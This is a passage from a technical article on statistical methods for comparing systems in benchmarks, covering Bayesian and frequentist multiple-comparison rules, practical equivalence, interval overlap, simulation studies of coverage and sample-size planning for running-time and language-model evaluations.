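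This happens for two reasons. The strongest claims have error probabilities near zero, so the list can include weak claims and still have a low average error probability. The flat prior also assumes that the systems in every pair differ, so even a random guess about which is better has only a 50% chance of being false. Benjamini-Hochberg allows for the possibility that the systems are equal in all 28 pairs. It would estimate the false share of the same 26 claims at up to 28 × 0.695/26, or 75%, against the list rule's 4.8%.

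In *Undesirable optimality results in multiple testing?*, Lewis and Thayer (2013) object to optimal rules that behave like this, arguing that a procedure for multiple comparisons should be more cautious than one that judges each pair alone. Their earlier work used a different loss function. According to *Recent developments towards optimality in multiple hypothesis testing*, the loss was 1 for a claim in the wrong direction and 0.05 for no claim, the same ratio that Benavoli and colleagues use. They proved that the resulting rule keeps the expected share of wrong-direction claims at 5% or less when the true means follow the normal distribution assumed in the prior. The prior therefore corrects for multiple comparisons, and the cut-off for each pair can stay at 0.95.

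Whether these guarantees hold also depends on the prior. Wen proved that Bayesian and frequentist control of the false discovery rate agree when the model is right and the number of tests is large, and found good agreement in simulations with around a thousand tests. A benchmark with 28 pairs has far fewer tests and gives little information about whether the prior is right. *False Discovery Rate Control via Bayesian Mirror Statistic* (2025) contrasts Bayesian rules, which can be quite sensitive to a wrong model of the real differences, with Benjamini-Hochberg, which needs no such model.

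Controlling the average error rate of a whole list suits a laboratory that will follow up every gene on it and can tolerate a few failures. Readers of a benchmark tend to look up one or two pairs, and the average error rate of the other claims does not help them. For a benchmark, it is safer to apply a cut-off to each pair and also report the expected number of sign errors in the whole list. On the language data, a list-level target of 1% would select the same 19 pairs as a per-pair cut-off of 0.95.

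### Differences too small to matter

With enough tasks, an analyst can be 99% sure that one system is faster by half a per cent. To avoid reporting differences too small to matter, the analyst can define a range of them, called the region of practical equivalence. The analyst then computes the posterior probability that A is faster by more than the region allows, that B is, and that the two are practically equivalent.

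For the eight-task example, the flat-prior posterior gives these probabilities:

| Differences that count as equivalent | A faster | Equivalent | B faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Up to 2% | 0.976 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Up to 5% | 0.957 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Up to 10% | 0.896 | 0.101 | 0.003 |
| Up to 25% | 0.384 | 0.615 | below 0.001 |

With a cut-off of 0.95, A counts as faster if the region of practical equivalence is 5% wide on each side, but the pair is undecided if the region is 10% wide on each side. To call the two systems equivalent, the analyst would have to ignore speedups of up to 41%.

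*A Bayesian Informative Shrinkage Approach for Large-scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing (BISHOT)* uses a rule that never leaves a pair undecided. The rule compares the probability of equivalence with the probability of a difference in each direction, weighting them by how serious each of the two kinds of mistake is. If both kinds are equally serious, it would choose A for the 10% region and equivalence for the 25% region on the same numbers.

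Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers pairwise on 54 datasets, 540 comparisons in all, and treated accuracy differences within one percentage point as practically equivalent. Significance tests at the 0.05 level found 199 differences. Of these, the Bayesian analysis with a 0.95 cut-off confirmed 142 as practical differences, declared 6 equivalent and left 51 undecided. It also declared 74 of the 341 non-significant comparisons equivalent.

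They conclude that the Bayesian analysis makes more decisions than the tests, 222 against 199, while claiming about 30% fewer differences. But the extra decisions come from one pair, a decision-tree algorithm called J48 and a slightly modified version of it, which the analysis found equivalent on 42 of the 54 datasets. Without that pair, the Bayesian analysis makes 179 decisions and the tests make 195.

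They also compared the classifiers across all 54 datasets together. Five of the ten pairs show how the verdicts change:

| First and second classifier | Wilcoxon p-value | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, AODE | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| AODE, J48 | 0.077 | 0.911 | 0.026 | 0.063 |
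| Hidden naive Bayes, J48 | 0.067 | 0.966 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| J48, modified J48 | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The two versions of J48 differ significantly but are practically equivalent. Naive Bayes and AODE also differ significantly, but adding a region of practical equivalence lowers the probability that AODE is better from close to 1 to 0.897, below the cut-off. These probabilities also depend on the model. For AODE and J48, a hierarchical model gave 0.46 for AODE being better and 0.51 for equivalence, compared with 0.911 and 0.026 in the table.

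The region of practical equivalence has to depend on the purpose of the comparison. Benavoli and colleagues consider one percentage point reasonable for classifiers and say that other fields may need a different value. For running times, the analyst could use the smallest speedup that would justify the work of switching systems. Wainer defines the region by the probability that one system beats the other on a task, so that researchers can use it without knowing the metric. This works poorly when differences are small but consistent. A compiler that is 1% faster than the old one on every task would always beat it, so the two could never be equivalent under this definition.

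Benavoli and colleagues also rely on the region to limit false claims, instead of correcting for multiple comparisons. On a small benchmark, the region reduces false claims but does not eliminate them. Suppose two equally fast systems are compared on eight tasks, with results as variable as those in the example and a known standard error. With a cut-off of 0.95, the chance of a false claim is 10% without a region and about 2% with a 5% region. Over 28 pairs of equally fast systems, the expected number of false claims falls from 2.8 to about 0.6. More tasks would reduce it further, because the standard error would shrink relative to the region.

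### Equivalence tests

Significance tests can also support a claim of equivalence if the analyst reverses the null hypothesis. To show that two systems are within 25% of each other, the analyst tests the hypotheses that A is at least 25% faster and that B is at least 25% faster, and claims equivalence only after rejecting both at the 0.05 level. For the eight tasks, the p-values are 0.384 and below 0.001, so the analyst cannot reject the first hypothesis and cannot claim equivalence. With the flat prior, these p-values are also the posterior probabilities of the two hypotheses.

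The Bayesian rule is slightly stricter than the test because it requires the sum of the two probabilities, not just each one, to be at most 0.05. If the eight log speedups had averaged exactly zero with the same spread, the test could have shown that the systems were within about 15% of each other, and the Bayesian rule within about 20%. Showing equivalence within 5% at this spread would take roughly 75 tasks. According to Wainer, equivalence tests are uncommon in machine learning and other areas of computing.

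### Waiting for intervals not to overlap

Another common rule is to compute an interval for each system and declare a winner only if the two intervals do not overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends this rule for comparing language models with credible intervals. This prevents claims about tiny gaps, but the rule is much stricter than it looks.

If each system's estimate has a standard error σ and the errors are independent, each 95% interval extends 1.96σ on both sides. The intervals separate only when the estimates differ by more than 3.92σ. The standard error of the difference is √2 × σ, so the rule requires

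*z* > 3.92/√2 = 2.77,

which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.006 and a probability of 0.997 that the better-looking system is better.

Hariri and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that a ranking is correct, in which a *z* of 1.645 corresponds to 0.95. This formula and the interval-overlap rule can lead to different conclusions from the same results. If two models have estimated accuracies of 0.70 and 0.62, each with a standard error of 0.03, their 95% intervals are 0.641 to 0.759 and 0.561 to 0.679. The intervals overlap, so there is no winner under the overlap rule, but *z* is 1.89 and the formula gives a 97% probability that the first model is better.

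The rule that two systems' intervals must not overlap is even stricter when the systems run on the same tasks, because intervals computed separately for each system ignore the pairing. If the systems' errors have a correlation of 0.5, *z* must reach 3.92 before the intervals separate. Running times vary far more between tasks than between systems, so their intervals would rarely separate.

*Contrasting Diversity Values*, a simulation study, found that 95% intervals overlapped in 99.5% of cases when the populations were the same. Checking whether 84% intervals overlapped came closest to reproducing a test at the 0.05 level, so an analyst who wants readers to compare intervals by eye could plot 84% intervals.

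*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, counts the neighbouring models whose 95% intervals do not overlap. Its charts also mark the lower end of the top model's interval, and models above that line count as indistinguishable from the top one. Readers who compare each model's score, rather than its interval, with the line use a much looser rule, because a score falls outside the other system's interval at a *z* of only 1.39, a p-value of about 0.17.

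Overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether a difference is significant. But if two systems' ordinary symmetric 95% intervals do not overlap, a paired test on the same data is significant at the 0.05 level, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two systems' standard errors. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), however, reports that systems with separate intervals often do not differ significantly once the analysis accounts for shared item difficulty. Shared difficulty cannot cause this. Asymmetric bootstrap intervals or a difference in how the two analyses resample the items are likelier explanations.

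### What to publish

A reader can choose a different cut-off, prior or correction only if the report contains enough to repeat the analysis. A benchmark report should give:

- **The result of every system on every task.** This includes tasks without a result, and whether the program timed out or nobody wrote one. Peña and Herbold (2025), in *SELU*, compared 24 language models on 22 software-engineering tasks and published their code, datasets, prompts and results. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* also records the model version and evaluation date for each leaderboard row, because proprietary models change over time.
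- **The number of pairs compared.** Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine language models. A reader sees only eight gaps between neighbours, but the ranking implies 36 comparisons, and three of the eight gaps were not significant after correction for all 36.
- **The scale and the model.** The report should specify the likelihood, how it treats missing results and whether it pools the systems.
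- **The priors, in numbers.** A standard deviation and a variance are easy to confuse, so the code that sets the prior should be available too. Readers can spot the mismatch between the shifted priors and the results of the language study only because the paper printed both.
- **The cut-off and any region of practical equivalence**, with the reason for each and the expected number of sign errors in the list.
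- **Results for every pair under at least two priors and one corrected test**, including the pairs that did not pass.

For the eight-task example, treated as one of 28 pairs, the entry could look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Shared tasks | 8, of which A won 6 |
| Average speedup of A | 1.22, with a 95% credible interval from 1.02 to 1.46 |
| Probability that A is faster, flat prior | 0.983 |
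| Probability that A is faster, centred prior of width 0.1 on the log speedup | 0.942 |
| Probability that the systems are within 5% of each other, flat prior | 0.036 |
| Wilcoxon p-value | 0.055, not significant before or after correction |

With a cut-off of 0.95, a reader who accepts the flat prior can claim that A is faster, but a reader who expects small differences or requires a corrected test has to leave the pair undecided.

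## How often each method errs on small samples

A 95% interval or a 5% error rate describes how a method performs over many uses, but on small samples the actual rates can be quite different. To check, researchers simulate benchmarks whose true values they have set, run each method on thousands of them and count the errors. Three recent studies have done this for AI evaluations. They mostly simulated pass-or-fail results on each question, and none simulated running times, so only some of their results apply to comparisons of speed.

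### Intervals for one system's accuracy

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They measured each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true accuracy. The standard 95% interval, which is the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, had only 92.5% coverage with 100 questions. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior and the Wilson interval, a frequentist formula designed for proportions, both had close to 95% coverage at every size.

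Scores of 0 or 100 account for about 1.9 of the 2.5 percentage points of the shortfall at 100 questions. At either score, the estimated standard error is zero, so the standard interval has no width. When all accuracies are equally likely, all 101 possible scores are too, so about 2% of the datasets have a score of 0 or 100. The standard interval covers the true accuracy 94% of the time if that accuracy is 50%, but only 88% of the time if it is 95%.

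The good result for the Bayesian intervals is partly built in, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the analysis used as its prior. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* contains a proof that credible intervals always have the right coverage on average over their prior. The idea is as follows:

1. The simulation draws a true value from the prior, then data from that true value.
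2. Drawing the data first and then a true value from the posterior for those data would produce the same pairs equally often.
3. In that second order, the 95% credible interval contains the true value with probability 0.95 for every dataset, by definition.
4. The overall coverage is therefore 95%, whether the benchmark has three questions or three thousand.

A simulation of this kind can expose a programming error or a poor approximation, but it can't show whether the prior suits real systems.

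Bowyer and colleagues therefore ran further tests in which they drew the true accuracies from other distributions, centred near 50%, 83% and 17%, but kept the uniform prior in the analysis. The Bayesian intervals were too wide on small datasets, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. They also fixed the accuracies of two models that answered the same questions and generated 3,000 datasets for each combination. When the two models were equally accurate, Bayesian and standard paired intervals had similar coverage. When the accuracies differed by 3 or 8 points, the Bayesian intervals had better coverage.

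These tests are better evidence than the 80,000 datasets, but they cover only cases where the true accuracies were more concentrated than the prior implied, which makes the intervals wider than necessary. A prior that is too narrow would make the intervals too narrow as well.

### Average and worst-case coverage

Frequentists and Bayesians disagree about what a simulation should measure. A frequentist wants at least 95% coverage whatever the true value is, so the worst case matters. A 95% Bayesian interval has 95% coverage on average over the prior. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) points out that if the prior is not uniform, the coverage is above 95% for some true values and below it for others.

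The difference can be large. The table compares a flat prior with a centred prior of width 0.1 when a benchmark estimates a log speedup with a known standard error of 0.10, as in the nine-task example. The last two columns use a cut-off of 0.95 for claiming that A is faster.

| True speedup of A | Coverage, flat prior | Coverage, centred prior | Chance of claiming A, flat prior | Chance of claiming A, centred prior |
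|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 95% | 99% | 5% | 1% |
| 1.11 | 95% | 96% | 26% | 9% |
| 1.22 | 95% | 78% | 64% | 37% |
| 1.35 | 95% | 41% | 91% | 75% |

If true speedups follow the centred prior, only about 0.3% of them fall in the bottom row or beyond, and the average coverage is 95%. For a pair with such a speedup, though, the interval misses the true value more often than not.

The average coverage also depends on the prior being roughly right. It falls to 89% if the true log speedups have twice the variance that the centred prior assumes, and rises to 98% if they have half. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) made the same comparison for priors with half and double the true variance, and found modest deviations from the target, with a tendency towards caution when the prior was too wide.

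A method can have good coverage and still produce unreliable claims, because coverage counts every interval, including the many that result in no claim. The flat prior has 95% coverage in every row of the table, but when true differences are small compared with the noise, many of the claims it leads to have the wrong sign. Partial pooling removes most of these wrong-sign claims.

### Comparing two systems on 15 to 100 items

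Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested a much wider range of methods to choose the defaults for evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations covered pass-or-fail results, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5, mainly with 15 to 100 items. Some of the data were synthetic, with pass rates from 2% to 98%. Others were small random samples from large real benchmarks, and the result on the full benchmark was treated as the truth.

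The table shows results for 95% intervals on the difference between two systems, computed from synthetic pass-or-fail data. The worst coverage is the lowest coverage in any one configuration, such as a particular pass rate and sample size.

| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | False positives | True differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 1.2% | 20.4% |
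| Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method | 97.4% | 89.0% | 2.3% | 24.4% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 25.6% |
| Bias-corrected (BCa) bootstrap | 73.0% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 41.4% |

The Bonett-Price interval adds one imaginary item that only the first system passes and one that only the second passes, then applies the usual formula. It did slightly better than the Bayesian method on worst-case coverage and false positives, and Arawjo recommends it for paired pass-or-fail data. However, both methods had false positive rates below the 5% limit, and the Bayesian method detected more of the true differences.

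The worst-case figures are also partly noise. Arawjo used 300 simulated datasets per configuration, so if an interval's true coverage were 95%, its measured coverage in each configuration would have a standard error of 1.3 points. Across several hundred configurations, the lowest measured coverage would be around 91% by chance alone. The 91.7% for Bonett-Price is therefore compatible with adequate coverage everywhere, while 89.0% is probably a real shortfall.

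Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, probably because of how it calculates the posterior. It draws 10,000 combinations of accuracies and correlation from the prior, then weights each by how well it fits the data. As the data grow, fewer combinations fit, so the result depends on a handful of them. MCMC sampling would avoid this problem because it concentrates on the values that fit.

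The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing items at random from the benchmark. On paired pass-or-fail data, the percentile version's interval contained the true difference 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. If the two systems agree on every item, every redrawn benchmark also shows no difference, and the interval has no width. On continuous scores, coverage rose from 92% with 15 items to 94.5% with 100, which is much closer to the target but no better than an ordinary *t*-interval.

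Arawjo chose the Bonett-Price interval for its worst-case performance, although it is 22% wider on average than a modified May-Johnson interval. The May-Johnson interval had an average coverage of 96.2%, but its coverage fell to 80% in one configuration with lopsided results, which Arawjo considered unacceptable. Someone confident that such results are rare in practice could reasonably choose the narrower interval.

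### Comparing every pair

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally accurate models on 400 shared questions, 2,000 times. Six uncorrected tests found at least one false difference in 19.2% of the runs, compared with 4.2% after Bonferroni's correction and 5.2% for a single overall test. The same paper's comparison of six real models cannot provide such error rates, because nobody knows whether the two differences that correction removed were false.

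The uncorrected rate is below the 26% that independent tests would give, because the pairs share systems. If the standard errors are known and equal, at least one pair passes the threshold exactly when the best and worst results are far enough apart. The exact rate for equal systems on the same tasks can then be calculated from the distribution of the gap between the largest and smallest of several normal values. For four systems this gives 20%, in line with the simulation.

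For eight systems and 28 pairs, the same calculation gives:

| Rule for each pair | Probability of at least one false claim |
|---|---|
| Two-sided test at 0.05, uncorrected | 51% |
| Posterior probability of at least 0.95, flat prior | 72% |
| Posterior probability of at least 0.9988, flat prior | 5% |

Independent tests would give 76% instead of the first figure. The last cut-off is slightly lower than the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.9991 because Bonferroni ignores the dependence between the pairs. These figures are for eight exactly equal systems, so they are more relevant to eight versions of a prompt than to eight programming languages.

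Arawjo compared the corrections on 3 to 20 systems. The table shows the probability of at least one false claim when all the systems are equal, and the probability of separating the truly best system from every other one, both averaged over sample sizes from 15 to 1,000 items.

| Correction | False claim, continuous scores | Best system found, continuous scores | False claim, pass or fail | Best system found, pass or fail |
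|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 39.3% | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 3.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 3.1% | 41.6% | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano-Wolf | 4.0% | 41.5% | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 3.5% | 45.5% | 2.5% | 26.0% |

Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer have identical error rates in this test because no systems differ, and in that case all three produce a false claim only if the smallest p-value is below the same limit. Benjamini-Hochberg looks nearly as strict only because all the systems are equal. It allows more false claims once some systems differ, which this test doesn't show.

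The choice among the family-wise methods matters little, since the most powerful one finds the best system only about two percentage points more often than Bonferroni. Romano-Wolf is riskier on very small samples. On real pass-or-fail data, it made a false claim 7.8% of the time with 10 items and 4.6% with 15. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items, and Shaffer's procedure for fewer items or whenever any system has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures.

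### Eight prompts and twenty items

One of Arawjo's demonstrations has the same number of comparisons as the programming-language study. In it, a student has written eight prompts for a small language model that sorts messages into categories, and wants to choose the best using 20 labelled examples. Arawjo ran all eight prompts on 120 support tickets, treated those results as the truth, and repeatedly drew samples of 20 tickets.

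Picking the prompt with the highest score was suboptimal in 43% of the draws. Comparing error bars of one standard error was too cautious to be useful, because the bars separated only 0.1% of the time. When bootstrap intervals were computed for the 28 differences, at least one failed to contain the true difference about 90% of the time, even after correction for the number of comparisons. With corrected Bonett-Price intervals, this happened only 0.6% of the time.

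The corrected Bonett-Price intervals are so cautious that with 20 tickets they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of the draws. With 80, they ruled it out in 97% and also eliminated about two of the other seven, and they never discarded the best prompt in 1,500 draws. The results for 80 tickets are probably optimistic. If the draws were without replacement, each sample of 80 contained two thirds of the 120-ticket pool that was treated as the truth, so the standard errors were only about 58% as large as they would be for 80 tickets from an unlimited supply.

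Arawjo did not build a Bayesian package because priors are hard for users to specify, some Bayesian intervals were too conservative, many methods need more computation, and much of the audience expects frequentist results. None of these reasons is evidence that Bayesian methods make more errors. Arawjo recommends a Bayesian interval for paired ratings and acknowledges that this counts in favour of Bayesian methods. Computation is a weak objection for a single benchmark, as the paired Bayesian method took about 5 milliseconds per comparison.

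### What applies to running times

The results for continuous scores are the closest match to log speedups. On these, an ordinary *t*-interval for the paired difference had 94.9% coverage with 15 items and 95.0% with 100. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test had a false positive rate of 4.8% and the paired *t*-test 4.9%, and each detected 54% of the true differences. The sign test, which ignores the sizes of the differences, detected 44%. The standard interval and the bootstrap fail badly mostly on results that can only be 0 or 1, whereas measured running times are almost never tied.

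These simulations leave out some problems that arise with running times. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can't produce a hundredfold win, and every simulated system attempted every item, whereas the Rosetta Code data have gaps and a time limit. Evalstats reports no statistics below 15 items, which would exclude all seven pairs involving F#.

The family-wise error rates apply more directly because, if each individual test works properly, they depend mainly on how the pairs share systems, which is the same for speed as for accuracy.

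### Simulating a planned benchmark

An analyst can avoid relying on other people's simulations by simulating the planned benchmark, including its missing results. For running times, the procedure could be:

1. **Set the design.** Fix the number of systems and tasks, and which systems will have a result on which tasks.
2. **Estimate the variation.** Use a pilot or published results to estimate how much log speedups vary from task to task, and how much repeated runs vary.
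3. **Choose several truths.** *Measured or Real?* (2026), which simulated six models on 2,365 shared questions, is a good template. It used one scenario with equal models, one with small gaps and one with clear gaps, and simulated 1,000 benchmarks for each. Its simpler comparison method separated 99.95% of the pairs when the gaps were clear and 33% when they were small, and made at least one false claim in 4.3% of the benchmarks with equal models.
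4. **Generate the results.** Each log time is the sum of a system effect, a task effect and a random remainder. Remove any time above the limit, as the real benchmark would.
5. **Run the complete analysis** on every simulated benchmark, including the correction or the prior, the cut-off and any rule for excluding tasks.
6. **Count the errors.** Record how often the analysis makes at least one false claim, what share of its claims have the wrong sign, how often it finds the real differences, and how often its intervals contain the truth.

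Existing data can replace step 4. To simulate two equal systems, Arawjo took real results and randomly swapped the two systems' scores on each item. The same swap on running times would preserve their outliers and skew, which a normal distribution would miss. For eight languages, the analyst would shuffle the available times among the languages within each task.

An error rate estimated from *R* simulations has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*R*), where *p* is the true rate. For a true rate of 5%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points with 300 simulations, 0.7 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 2,000.

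In the third step, a frequentist would run each assumed true difference separately and report the worst error rate, while a Bayesian would draw the true differences from a distribution of plausible values and report the average error rate. Doing both takes little extra work and shows how much the conclusions depend on that distribution.

If a Bayesian rule leads to too many false claims, the analyst can raise its cut-off until the rate of false claims in simulations is acceptable. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) describes this practice for clinical trials whose results are checked several times as patients enrol. With non-informative priors, the methods that control the error rate of a frequentist trial also work for the Bayesian rule. Benchmark developers need the same adjustment if they keep adding tasks until a difference appears.

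### How many tasks are enough

For two systems, a normal approximation gives the number of tasks needed to detect a true log speedup δ with 80% probability:

*n* ≈ [(*z* + 0.84) × σ/δ]²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the log speedup between tasks and *z* is the threshold of the test, 1.96 for one comparison and 3.12 for 28 with Bonferroni's correction. Estimating σ from the same data adds about two tasks in the first case and five in the second. The table includes these. It also gives the number of tasks at which a 95% interval would extend no further than δ on each side.

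| Standard deviation between tasks | True speedup | Tasks for an interval of this half-width | Tasks to detect it, one pair | Tasks to detect it, 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.214 (eight-task example) | 1.05 | 77 | 153 | 308 |
| 0.214 | 1.10 | 22 | 42 | 85 |
| 0.214 | 1.22 | 7 | 11 | 23 |
| 1.0 | 1.22 | 99 | 199 | 398 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 11 | 19 | 38 |

A benchmark with a few dozen tasks can compare 28 pairs of programs if the differences are around 20% for similar programs or around twofold for very different ones. Pass-or-fail tests need many more tasks. If two AI models disagree on 30% of the tasks and one is truly 10 percentage points more accurate, detecting the difference takes about 230 tasks for a single pair and 460 for 28 pairs.

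Correcting for 28 comparisons roughly doubles the number of tasks required. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, needed a larger correction because it compared 37 models, or 666 pairs. With 100 paired observations, the correction raised the smallest difference it could reliably detect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.28 after correction would take almost three times as many observations.

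*Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms* (Campelo and Wanner, 2019) suggests two ways to reduce the number of tasks needed. The first is to compare every system only with one reference system, if that answers the question. With eight systems, this leaves seven tests and requires about 1.6 times as many tasks as a single pair, instead of twice as many for all 28 pairs. The second is to plan for average power instead of worst-case power. With Holm's procedure, if all 28 pairs differ by the same amount, aiming for 80% power on average takes about an eighth fewer tasks than guaranteeing it for the pair with the strictest significance limit.

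Both methods require the analyst to decide in advance on the smallest difference worth detecting. Campelo and Wanner prefer pairwise tests for planning partly because that difference is easy to express for two systems but hard for an overall test. If the number of tasks is fixed, the analyst can instead solve the sample-size formula for the smallest detectable difference.

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five harnesses, the software that lets a language model act as an agent, on 18 tasks. The paired differences had standard deviations of 0.34 to 0.58, so the comparison could detect only large effects, with the smallest detectable gaps ranging from 0.22 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Collecting the results for one configuration a second time moved its average by up to 0.233, about as much as the smallest of these gaps.

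More repeated runs would reduce only that kind of noise. According to *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018), the number of tasks is calculated to achieve the desired power, and the number of runs per task is calculated separately to make each task's result accurate enough. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports that its original calculation counted pairs of runs, although its power depended on its 36 tasks. Some of its later comparisons used only 18 tasks, and there the smallest detectable difference in token count, a ratio measure like running time, was as large as 78%.

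All of these figures assume unrelated tasks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of shared sources on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. For a score based on 40 random tasks, the standard deviation was 7.1 percentage points. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, it rose to 9.0, so the score was only about as precise as one from 26 random tasks. Published results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the increase for a typical new system to within 3%.

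Survey statisticians call the increase in variance the design effect. For groups of *m* tasks whose results have correlation ρ, it is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. In a comparison, ρ is the correlation between the log speedups on related tasks, which could be lower than the correlation between one system's scores. If all 16 Rosetta Code sorting tasks are among the 37 tasks that C and Go share, and the other 21 are unrelated, the 37 tasks would be equivalent to about 22 independent ones if the sorting results had a correlation of 0.1, and about 13 if it were 0.3.
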